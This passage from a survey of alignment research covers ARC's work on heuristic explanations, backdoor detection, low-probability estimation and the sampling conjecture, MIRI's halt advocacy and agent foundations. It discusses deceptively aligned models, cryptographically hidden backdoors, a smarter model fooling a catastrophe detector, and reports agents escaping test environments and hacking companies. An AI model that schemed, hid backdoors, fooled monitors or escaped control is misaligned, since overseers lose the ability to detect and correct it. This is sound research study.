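| Heuristic explanations | Explain a network's behaviour in a form that a program can use | Low-probability estimation and anomaly detection |
| Low-probability estimation | Estimate how often a model fails catastrophically | Alignment robustness |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Notice when a model produces its output in an unusual way | ELK and alignment robustness |
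| ELK | Get a model to report what it knows | Alignment robustness, and rewards based on what the model knows |
| Alignment robustness | Keep a model aligned on unfamiliar inputs | Intent alignment |

Low-probability estimation does not depend on solving ELK, so ARC could make progress on deceptive alignment even if it never got a model to report honestly. The idea is to look for an explanation of how a catastrophe could happen, rather than an actual input that causes one. Developers would then choose models for which no such explanation exists. This would be a stronger assurance than a failed search for bad inputs, but only if the method is good enough at finding explanations that failing to find one is evidence that none exists.

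Hilton also listed open problems. One was capacity allocation. Explaining every aspect of a model well would probably be too hard, so a method would have to concentrate on behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. Another was what form an explanation should take. It might be a probability distribution over a network's internal states, but some explanations might not correspond to any single distribution.

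### What a defender can detect

ARC had also studied a simplified version of the problem as a game about backdoors, hidden changes that make a model behave differently when given a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines the game. An attacker chooses a function that answers 0 or 1 and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds a second function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could hide the change too easily.

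Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender wins by repeatedly learning a new function from examples and taking a vote on the correct answer. A defender with limited computing time can defend any class of functions that it can learn efficiently, and some that it cannot. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are especially easy to defend when every input is equally likely. A rare exception must come at the end of a long series of questions, so the defender only has to check how many questions the input passes through. But under common cryptographic assumptions, no efficient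 defender can do noticeably better than guessing for general circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the altered function.

In the analogy with deceptive alignment, the original function is a cooperative model, the altered one is a deceptive model, and the trigger is an input on which it stops cooperating. The analogy fails for the random trigger, because a real model's deception need not work for a trigger picked at random. Christiano and colleagues distrusted defences based on learning, because learning is what would have produced the deception. They preferred defences that inspect how the function computes its answer, such as the one for decision trees, but they had few examples.

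The result about circuits gives some support to Vaintrob's point that cryptography can hide the reason for a program's behaviour. ARC answered that ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, though a trained network may well be obscure in a looser sense. Developers also have the whole training history to work with. In the proof's construction, a defender who knew the attacker's original secret key could easily find the trigger.

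### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He had volunteered to write up ARC's plans but kept putting it off because he never felt he fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw them. He left because he had become very sceptical of the plans. He then published three posts on the obstacles, with ARC's support, though by then he worked for the European AI Office and was speaking for himself. The first post set out the problem that worried him most, which was whether ARC could find the explanations at all. The other two each covered one use of explanations, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* and *Low Probability Estimation*.

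According to Matolcsi, ARC hoped to train an explanation alongside the model. A loss would measure how good the explanation was, and a procedure like gradient descent would improve it using a limited share of the model's training budget. The plan depended on the no-coincidence principle, which Matolcsi was not convinced held even in mathematics. He cited the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians believe that such a grid exists for every size divisible by four, but ARC could find no simple reason why. ARC therefore had to think that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason.

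He was more worried about facts that a network picks up from its data. A model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama", and the full reason lies in American history. ARC already let explanations take such facts as given. But if an explanation can also take "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as given, it does nothing for safety, because a deceptively aligned model would show the same behavior.

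ARC did not plan to draw a strict line between these cases. It hoped that the loss would make the procedure explain the most important things first, but Matolcsi saw no way to arrange this. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. By most standards, an explanation that traces both facts to gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But a procedure rewarded for such discoveries might use its whole budget working out physics that the model never learned, and never reach the part of the network that plans to deceive people.

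Deceptive alignment, also called scheming, is especially hard to explain. A model performs equally well in training whether it is honest or scheming, and mentioning the scheming doesn't make an explanation simpler in any ordinary sense. So ARC would need a loss that reliably rewards explanations for covering scheming but not for covering the countless other details that also have no effect on performance. Matolcsi did not think ARC had a good idea of how to construct one.

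While Matolcsi was at ARC, much of its theoretical work assumed that a reliable catastrophe detector existed. The detector might be a trusted weaker model that could judge a stronger model's actions if given a very long time to think, so it would be too slow to check every action. Researchers could instead join it to the stronger model, explain why the combination so rarely reports a catastrophe, and hope to trace that explanation back to the relevant parts of the stronger model. Matolcsi knew of no actual plan for this last step.

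He also raised difficulties that come from the model's surroundings. People usually explain events by the goals of competent agents. For example, they expect food in a shop because the staff are paid to put it there. If the AI system hired guards, an explanation of the vault would need the same kind of reasoning. But "the AI system wants the camera to show a diamond and is good at its job" explains an honest system and a cheating one equally well. ARC had not settled how much reasoning of this kind to allow.

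If an explanation has to grow along with the model, a company that builds on a network it trained years earlier would have no explanation to start from. Matolcsi believed ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the plan.

Matolcsi compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic from both ends. The mathematicians and experimenters, who studied tiny networks, were laying bricks in Liverpool while the others planned the road in New York. He gave the ambitious plan about a 0 per cent chance of working, while his former colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 per cent. He still thought that ARC might find a useful technique along the way, and that it deserved credit for having a plan when most interpretability researchers had none. He said he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks doing different algorithmic tasks. ARC had started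 with networks that find the second-largest number in a list.

### ARC's replies

One defender of the plan answered the point about capacity by comparing explanation to training. Gradient descent also works with limited capacity, and nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive from others. Training settles this by minimising a single loss. With a suitable loss, an explanation might treat as basic only the facts that the model treats as basic. Deception is a strategy, not a basic fact, so the explanation would have to account for it.

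Matolcsi was still unconvinced. He was not very surprised that training builds a useful model of the world, since the loss rewards this. But training's preference for simple, accurate models does not necessarily remove scheming, and he could not see why the same process would find scheming that has no effect on the loss. The comparison shows that a system can allocate its own effort well towards a goal, but ARC's difficulty was stating the goal.

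Hilton, replying for himself rather than for ARC, did not defend the full plan either. He thought ARC's best chance lay in an intermediate goal, developing a formal theory of heuristic explanations well enough that people could convincingly apply it to neural networks. He thought such a theory would probably be useful for something, as a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms would be. Three of Matolcsi's objections worried him most: that anomaly detection might raise too many false alarms, that estimates of very small probabilities might be too noisy to use, and that ARC had no good way to handle facts that come from data. He agreed that the whole project was daunting, and said ARC's main priority was to find and test concrete questions on which it could be proved wrong.

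Matolcsi replied that even the smaller goal would run into facts learned from data. After discussing it with others, Hilton largely conceded this, because any model realistic enough to be dangerous will have learned from real data. The only exception they could think of was estimating rare failures on a formally defined distribution of inputs, with a formal definition of catastrophe. Another network that generates realistic inputs could provide such a distribution, but that network would also have learned from data and would need to be explained too. Hilton still thought the problem would be easier to solve once there was a working theory of explanation, but he now wanted ARC to do some work on both at once.

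In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC commented on Matolcsi's post that ARC now had much clearer answers, which might not be more comforting but were bolder and easier to prove wrong. ARC no longer treated some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as beyond explanation. It now wanted to explain everything about a purely computational system. For instance, it should be able to work out from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen hurts its chances against a given opponent, and do so more accurately than by playing out a batch of games. (The comparison with sampling is part of the conjecture that ARC had adopted by then.)

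The researcher said this made capacity allocation largely unnecessary. ARC now imagined a family of estimators that become more accurate as they use more computing time, and a single explanation about as large as the network. The explanation would describe all the structure that training had put into the network, including any machinery for scheming, so nobody would have to decide in advance which parts mattered. The estimators would deal with unimportant details as they ran, so the explanation could leave those details out.

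ARC would still use facts from data, but it would learn them separately, keep them as simple as possible, and then explain the network's behaviour given those facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to store, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it as a starting point. The researcher acknowledged that choosing which facts about the data to include still raised a question of allocation, and that ARC had not yet tested this part. ARC could test it quickly once it could explain networks in purely computational settings.

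If this works, it answers Matolcsi's point about scheming, because an explanation that covers everything the network has learned cannot leave the scheming out. But in 2025 Matolcsi was already daunted by the explanations ARC was planning, which were less complete. The researcher acknowledged that the changes made the agenda look much more ambitious and moved the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC also does not promise that an AI system built by another AI system will be aligned. It would try to help AIs working on that problem as it tries to help human researchers, by giving them better alignment techniques.

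## 2024–2026: MIRI as a policy organisation, and agent foundations without it

MIRI's new goal, a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, was much easier to explain than its old one. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote that nothing less would keep misaligned systems from destroying humanity. Two teams worked towards a halt. The communications team addressed the public and had about seven full-time members by the end of 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. The Technical Governance Team, started by Thiergart and Barnett, worked out how a halt could operate and explained it to officials.

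### Designing a halt

The Technical Governance Team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), considers four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Governments might leave AI companies mostly alone, as they do now. The United States might run a national project to reach superintelligence first. Countries might slow one another down through sabotage and threats. Or they might build the off switch that MIRI wanted and use it, a scenario called "Off Switch and Halt". The agenda rejects the first three as carrying an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

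The team then drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), under which countries would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities but keep using today's safe applications. Enforcement would depend on hardware, because training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. In *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, Soares argued that the United States and China should treat these chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop any company or other state from going ahead alone.

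Counting chips becomes less effective if researchers learn to train powerful systems with fewer of them, so a lasting halt would also have to restrict some research, which is harder to monitor than a warehouse full of hardware. In late 2025, MIRI was still working out basic details, such as how to verify what a chip is doing without letting its owner tamper with the check, and which laws would have to require it.

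### The book and what followed

The communications team spent much of 2025 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published that September. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. One of their main ideas is that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them, a version for general readers of Soares's earlier worry that gradient descent produces computations nobody chose.

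The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, reviewers were often polarised, and producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. Several members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that autumn, and Aaron Scher of the governance team spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verifying AI agreements.

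In 2026 MIRI put more effort into responding to the news. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary channel. The channel also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, because MIRI hoped that readers drawn by these subjects would become more open to its view of extinction risk. A workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted six papers from the governance team.

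MIRI's argument about rogue AI became less hypothetical that summer. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in an anniversary post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test environments and hacked other companies. By the autumn, according to MIRI, several AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. MIRI published one memo arguing that AI agents would soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control and another collecting signs that China was willing to negotiate.

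MIRI did not soften its demands. In IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), Soares put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50 per cent. He wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work on specialised systems, such as those for cancer research.

It is hard to say how much of the change in opinion MIRI caused. Most of MIRI's evidence is what people told it, and the incidents of 2026 would have alarmed many people who had never heard of the book. MIRI wrote in late 2025 that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence, and it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign, donotaccept.ai, with an agency called Don't Panic. The forum user rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, supported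 the idea of a campaign but thought the video would persuade few newcomers, because it never defined superintelligence or explained why it would kill anyone. A commenter replied that plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and knew the idea. MIRI could settle that disagreement cheaply by showing the video to strangers and asking them questions.

### What MIRI spends, and on what

MIRI dropped its plan for a fundraiser at the end of 2024 and ran one a year later, its first since 2019.

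| Year | Spending | Reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million projected for the end of the year |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | $10 million expected before the fundraiser |
| 2026 | About $8 million (median projection) | Roughly tripled by large donations |

The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, a little over half of its target, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. About 155 returning donors provided 62 per cent of the individual donations. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. So MIRI continued to attract funding after its change of direction, and at least some earlier supporters kept giving.

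The 2026 projection set aside $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research figure now includes most of the governance work, so it does not indicate a return to alignment. In December 2025 MIRI said it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", although some outsiders believed it had stopped funding alignment research altogether. MIRI did not describe the work or give a figure for it.

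With its reserves tripled, MIRI could easily afford a few mathematicians, so its plans must leave them out because its leaders expect little from the research.

### A team without an institution

Several of the former researchers and their supporters set up AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network) to give the work a new home. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI members but received only relatively small amounts. One of the people involved later wrote that there was still no proper institution, that researchers would probably have to keep applying for money separately, and that they would welcome someone who could turn AFFINE into a better home.

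Not everyone involved wanted a single organisation with a single agenda. One commenter thought the researchers should start with an umbrella body that handles administration and lets each of them follow their own ideas, and that a shared agenda would be a good sign only if it emerged by itself. This suits a subject where nobody knows which concepts are right. But it is harder to persuade donors to fund an umbrella body than a project with a leader and a plan, and each researcher still has to spend time on applications, as Demski did in 2024.

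Garrabrant and Demski left MIRI and became independent researchers. Vanessa Kosoy was better placed, since she had always worked at some distance from the Berkeley team, and she has founded her own research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. MIRI's withdrawal therefore affected the three best-known lines of work differently. Kosoy's programme already had a method that other mathematicians could take up, while the other two depended more on a few people having time to think.

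### Condensation: when two minds must share a concept

Sam Eisenstat, another member of the old team, has developed a theory called condensation, about what makes one set of concepts better than another. It can be pictured as writing notes now to answer questions later. Each note is labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and anyone answering a question has to read every note with that label. Ordinary information theory is about keeping the total length of the notes short. Condensation also requires that answering any question, or any group of questions, takes as little reading as possible.

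If three fair coins, A, B and C, are tossed, each result takes one bit to record. One question is how A and B landed, and the other is how A and C landed. In principle, answering either question requires reading two bits, and answering both requires reading three.

| Notes | Bits read for "A and B?" | Bits read for "A and C?" | Bits read for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C on separate notes | 2 | 2 | 3 |
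| A and B on one note, C on another | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B on one note, A and C on another | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Only the separate notes reach the minimum in every column. What makes this interesting is that any other way of reaching the minimum must also give A a note of its own. Suppose the notes that serve both questions contain $s$ bits, those for "A and B?" alone contain $p$ bits, and those for "A and C?" alone contain $q$ bits. Reaching the minimum means that

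$$s + p = 2, \qquad s + q = 2, \qquad s + p + q = 3,$$

so $s = 1$. A reader of the first question reads exactly as many bits as the answer contains, so the shared note cannot hold any information beyond A and B. For the same reason it cannot hold any beyond A and C. The only thing that both pairs have in common is A, so the shared note must record A, although it might do so in a different code, such as 0 for heads instead of 1.

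Two people who organise this information well will therefore end up with the same concept, even if they have never met. Eisenstat's theorems extend this kind of match to larger sets of variables. If the theorems applied to neural networks, they would help with ontology identification, because condensation gives a condition under which ARC's predictor must have something corresponding to a diamond.

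The condition is hard to meet. The two minds have to care about the same questions, and a network trained to predict pixels may not need the questions that make "diamond" a good concept for people. A trained network might also organise its information wastefully. The information may also not divide cleanly. If two fair bits agree nine times out of ten, they share about half a bit of information, but no note contains exactly that half bit, because neither bit determines anything about the other with certainty. In that case no set of notes reaches the minimum, and two people's concepts can match less closely. The theory replaces a vague hope that good concepts are universal with a claim that mathematicians can prove under stated assumptions, but it does not show that any real model has human concepts.

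### Trusting a better-informed successor

Demski chose to keep working on tiling, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor that it builds or becomes. The easy case has a short proof. Suppose an agent must choose between actions, and the successor will have its own estimate $s_a$ of the value $U_a$ of each action $a$. The agent trusts the successor if, on learning those estimates, it would adopt them as its own. The successor takes the action with the highest estimate, so the agent's expected result from handing over the choice is

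$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a s_a\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[s_a] \;=\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_a].$$

The right-hand side is the best the agent can expect from choosing now. For example, one road is worth 5 for certain, while another is worth 10 or 2 with equal chance. If the agent chooses now, it takes the uncertain road and expects 6. A successor who will know that road's value before choosing gets 10 half the time and 5 the other half, so the agent expects 7.5 from handing over the choice. The agent does not need to predict what the successor will do.

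This proof assumes that the value of an action does not depend on who will choose it, and the assumption fails when others can predict the agent. Suppose someone stranded in the desert meets a driver who will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him on arrival. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so a successor that picks the best action will refuse. The driver foresees this and leaves her behind. She would do better with a successor that keeps its promises even when they no longer benefit it. Infra-Bayesianism dealt with a similar conflict by making the agent remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed the other way, so that it keeps to its original plan.

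The assumption about trust also leaves the safety problem open. The formula specifies what an agent should do if it trusts its successor's estimates, but people overseeing an AI system want to know whether they should trust it. The system could estimate accurately what will happen and use those estimates to pursue goals those people don't share. To help with this, a tiling theorem would have to derive trust from something people can check about the successor, such as how they trained it.

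### Guarantees for learners

Kosoy's programme aims to prove what a learning agent can achieve in a world it cannot fully model. Learning theorists measure this by regret, the difference between the reward the agent earned and the reward the best strategy in hindsight would have earned. An agent with low regret may do badly at first but soon does nearly as well as that strategy.

Measuring regret normally requires each option to have a fixed average payoff. Suppose instead that one slot machine's average payoff can drift in any way between 40 and 60 cents, and another's between 50 and 55. Neither has a fixed average to compare against. The 2024 work on imprecise bandits compares the learner with the best guarantee, here 50 cents a round from the second machine, and limits how far a learner who does not know the ranges can fall short of it. In 2026 other researchers reported that infra-Bayesian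 agents outperform ordinary reinforcement learning in the worst case. This is not very surprising, because these agents are designed for the worst case.

Agent foundations has therefore continued since 2024, but on a small scale. Condensation is a new idea, researchers are extending Kosoy's work, and tiling is a well-stated problem that is still mostly unsolved. If MIRI's objection was that the work could not be finished in time, none of this refutes it. These results concern idealised reasoners, and a developer training a large language model in 2026 could not use any of them to make it safer.

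### How people now judge the earlier work

Within MIRI, opinion of the old team is warmer than its closure suggests. Sabien called it a "slam dunk at the time", and he also drew some general lessons from MIRI's projects when a reader asked which had been "home runs" and how MIRI could tell. He said that projects had a chance only when somebody with a clear vision owned them, that small, clear projects succeeded more often than large, vague ones, and that MIRI's estimates of its own odds had been fairly accurate. He admitted that his answers were impressions and said it was hard to draw lessons that would help an outsider predict what MIRI would do next.

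Some outsiders treat MIRI's withdrawal as evidence against the whole field. One argued on LessWrong that MIRI was the first to fund AI safety research and still had money, so its decision that such research was not worth funding should count for something. Another agreed that the work MIRI had supported probably wouldn't yield many useful results, but thought it wrong to extend this to all agent foundations. This commenter was more hopeful about other lines of theory, including natural abstractions, which has aims close to those of condensation, and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the shape of a model affects what it learns. As far as the commenter knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had considered only natural abstractions among these. The reply is partly sound, since MIRI's leaders know most about the projects they sponsored. In the discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and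 Strategy Update*, the critic who doubted MIRI's concepts also worried that the general move towards policy would leave fewer people to try other concepts.

The harshest criticism is about deep learning. A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book complained that MIRI's central argument had not changed, even though the systems Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 were hand-coded and today's are large neural networks. The reviewer suggested that training on human writing might give models human values along with human knowledge. Sabien replied that the architecture had never been central to the argument. In his account, Yudkowsky held that a very capable system would be hard to align even if its builders understood every part, so a system that nobody understands is worse.

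His reply defends the warning better than it defends the research. A general argument that powerful systems are dangerous may not need to mention neural networks, but a theory meant to make those systems safe eventually has to cover them, and agent foundations does not yet do so. Its supporters can answer, as Sabien does, that the team's ideas shaped how people think about agency in AI. But it is hard to tell whether researchers would have thought of the same ideas anyway once they had capable models to study.

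Whether the team's work can still matter depends partly on how long the period of near-human AI lasts. In a discussion of *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to its case, one critic objected that the conclusion depended heavily on a very fast takeoff, and asked whether it would change if people had three years to work with near-human AI before anything was obviously superintelligent. If there is such a period, AI systems could do much of the slow mathematics, whereas Soares's estimate of a century was for people working unaided. A few well-posed problems in condensation or tiling would then be worth having ready.

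## 2025–2026: ARC's sampling conjecture and Christiano's return

Christiano left ARC in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. While he was there, ARC stopped trying to list the properties of an ideal estimator and instead aimed to match random testing with the same amount of computation. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) described ELK as sensible philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on existing models. With the new target, ARC can test any new algorithm by comparing its error with that of random testing.

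### Why ARC expects explanations to exist

The target depends on a belief about mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why people are often confident about statements that nobody has proved. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of π's decimal expansion in the long run, because the first million digits fit that pattern and nobody can think of a reason why a digit should become more common later. If 3 turned out to make up 11 per cent of the digits in the long run, people would expect to find out why. Gowers proposed a no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

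The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turned this idea into a formal conjecture about circuits. The circuits have $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, and they are reversible, so every output comes from exactly one input. ARC considered circuits with the unusual property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

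With $n = 10$, the circuit has 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A circuit that scrambled its inputs at random would turn about a thousand of these, or one in 1,024, into outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it would do this to none of them is roughly $e^{-1024}$, or one in $10^{445}$. So a circuit with the property almost certainly has it for a reason. For example, the circuit might flip every bit, which turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

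ARC conjectured that a reasonably fast program could check such reasons. The program would receive a circuit and a string of advice and accept or reject.

1. For every circuit that has the property, some advice of reasonable length makes the program accept.
2. For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If the second condition covered every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a logical puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt that claim. ARC's version is much weaker because the program may accept a bad explanation, provided that this is rare among random circuits.

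ARC's first attempt at a conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input. But a program could check for that without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. The later version avoids this problem. When $n$ is 100, a random circuit still has an enormous number of inputs that break the property, but a tester would need about $2^{100}$ tries to find one.

The principle does not cover every coincidence. Hilton gave the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify. There are about a thousand of these, so something that should happen 1 per cent of the time will happen in about ten of them, and ARC does not claim that all ten have a reason.

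ARC wrote that it would want to know if the conjecture was false, because it might then lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction. It also thought that the conjecture, if true, was probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. So the conjecture is more likely to be refuted than proved. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows, as its main result, that the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, given a plausible extra assumption. This makes the conjecture somewhat easier to attack, because a counterexample to a stronger version would also count against the original or the assumption.

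In the personal notes *refuting NCP*, the writer guessed that the principle holds for many "squishy" systems, for dull reasons, but not in general. The writer later marked the supposed counterexamples as ones that "don't count", so the notes do not settle the matter. If neural networks are squishy in this sense, ARC might not need the fully general principle, but it would need an argument about networks in particular.

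### The matching sampling principle

Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, developers need to be able to use the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, starts from a simple training scheme in which developers build a detector that judges whether a model's output is catastrophic, perhaps by having several AI systems investigate it at length. They then look for the kinds of input on which the model most often triggers the detector, while training the model to trigger it as rarely as possible.

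The scheme has two main problems. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which ARC hoped to deal with later through mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers also have to estimate how often a very rare catastrophe happens, and ARC concentrated on this problem.

Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three are true for one input in $10^{18}$, so a tester would need about $10^{18}$ random inputs to see a single case. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million inputs, three million in all, and multiply the results. These are minimum figures, because a million inputs would show each condition only about once, but even a hundred cases of each would take only 300 million inputs.

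The difficulty is knowing that the conditions are independent. If the same rare input triggered all three, the true frequency would be one in a million, and the estimate would be a trillion times too low. For a real network, ARC wants an algorithm to produce the estimate from an explanation in a formal language, which might be as large and as hard to read as the network. It does not expect people to find structure like this independence by looking.

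ARC calls its conjecture about such algorithms the matching sampling principle. In the main version, every architecture $M$, which turns a context $c$ and an input $x$ into a number, has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$. Every setting $\theta$ of the weights has an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most a constant times the length of $\theta$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimator then has three properties.

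1. It runs in time $O\big(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\big)$, meaning at most a constant times the cost of running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.
2. Its error is at least as small as that of random sampling, on average over contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big]$$

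3. It is mechanistic.

For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the estimator has about as much time as it takes to run the network on 10,000 random inputs, and it must be at least as accurate as the average of those runs. The context $c$ is there to stop the explanation from simply containing the answer for the estimator to copy. The context works like a randomly chosen question about the network, and a short explanation cannot list the answers to every possible question.

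The main version of the conjecture is a worst-case claim because it covers every setting of the weights, however contrived. The claim is only that an explanation exists, so ARC also stated a version in which a computer finds the explanation during training. ARC has made the most progress on the average-case version.

| Version | Networks it covers | Where the explanation comes from |
|---|---|---|
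| Worst case | Every setting of the weights | One exists, but it may be hard to find |
| "Train and explain" | Those that a given training procedure produces, on average | A second procedure builds it, in about the time that training takes |
| Average case | Those with random weights, on average | None is needed |

If building the explanation took as long as training, a model would cost developers about twice as much. ARC considered this a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

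ARC used the example of a circuit with 100 input bits to argue that matching random sampling should be possible. A simple calculation gives a 50 per cent chance that the circuit outputs 1, but the true figure is 49 per cent. Random sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. ARC expects a gap this large to have a cause, since it is not due to chance. Perhaps different parts of the circuit use the same input bits. If so, the explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit.

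Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations, for no particular reason. The explanation can still include the fact that only ten bits matter, so the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations, which takes far fewer than 10,000 runs. If it had time for only 512, it would do only slightly better than random sampling. ARC therefore aims to match sampling in general, and hopes to do much better on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure.

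That hope matters a great deal for safety, because the principle guarantees very little about rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has probability $p$ and a tester can do $N$ random runs. The principle allows a squared error of about $p/N$. Guessing that the catastrophe never happens has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $1/N$. So for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe and a million runs, an estimator that always returned 0 would satisfy the accuracy condition. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that the guess of zero is already extremely accurate in absolute terms, so it is hard to improve on.

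### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, gave the usual rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

For example, suppose a program takes 20 bits of input, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because the runs show only those hundred outputs and there is no reason to expect the other million to be similar. ARC believes that if the program always outputs 1, there is a short explanation. The estimator may answer 1 only if it receives that explanation.

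This rule would be strange in most science, but it makes sense when a program, such as a deceptively aligned model, might have been selected to pass tests. Winer applies the same rule to parts of a network. If two neurons are active together on a hundred samples, a mechanistic estimate still cannot rely on them usually being active together.

His main example is about prime factors. The number 6 is 2 × 3, so it has an even number of prime factors, while 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and has an odd number. The Liouville function $\lambda$ gives 1 for numbers like 6 and −1 for numbers like 8. Winer wants to know its average over the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. Both methods calculate $\lambda$ for $m$ of these numbers and add up the results, but they divide the sum by different amounts:

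$$\text{sampling: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \text{ checked}} \lambda(i) \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i \text{ checked}} \lambda(i)$$

If someone checks 1,000 out of a billion numbers and finds 520 with an even number of prime factors and 480 with an odd number, counting each even case as +1 and each odd case as −1 gives a sum of 40. Random sampling divides this by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. The mechanistic estimator assumes that the unchecked numbers balance out, so it divides by a billion and gives 0.00000004. The true average is very close to 0, so the mechanistic estimate is much better here. Both methods could check the same randomly chosen numbers, since ARC's rule only forbids assuming that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones.

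The mechanistic estimator assumes that about half of all numbers have an even number of prime factors, which mathematicians have proved. It also assumes that the values for different numbers are unrelated, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis but is unproved. If 60 per cent of the numbers had an even number of prime factors, random sampling would soon give an average near 0.2, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near 0. ARC answers that such an imbalance would have a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice. The no-coincidence principle is therefore needed to make the matching sampling principle plausible.

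### Estimating a random network without running it

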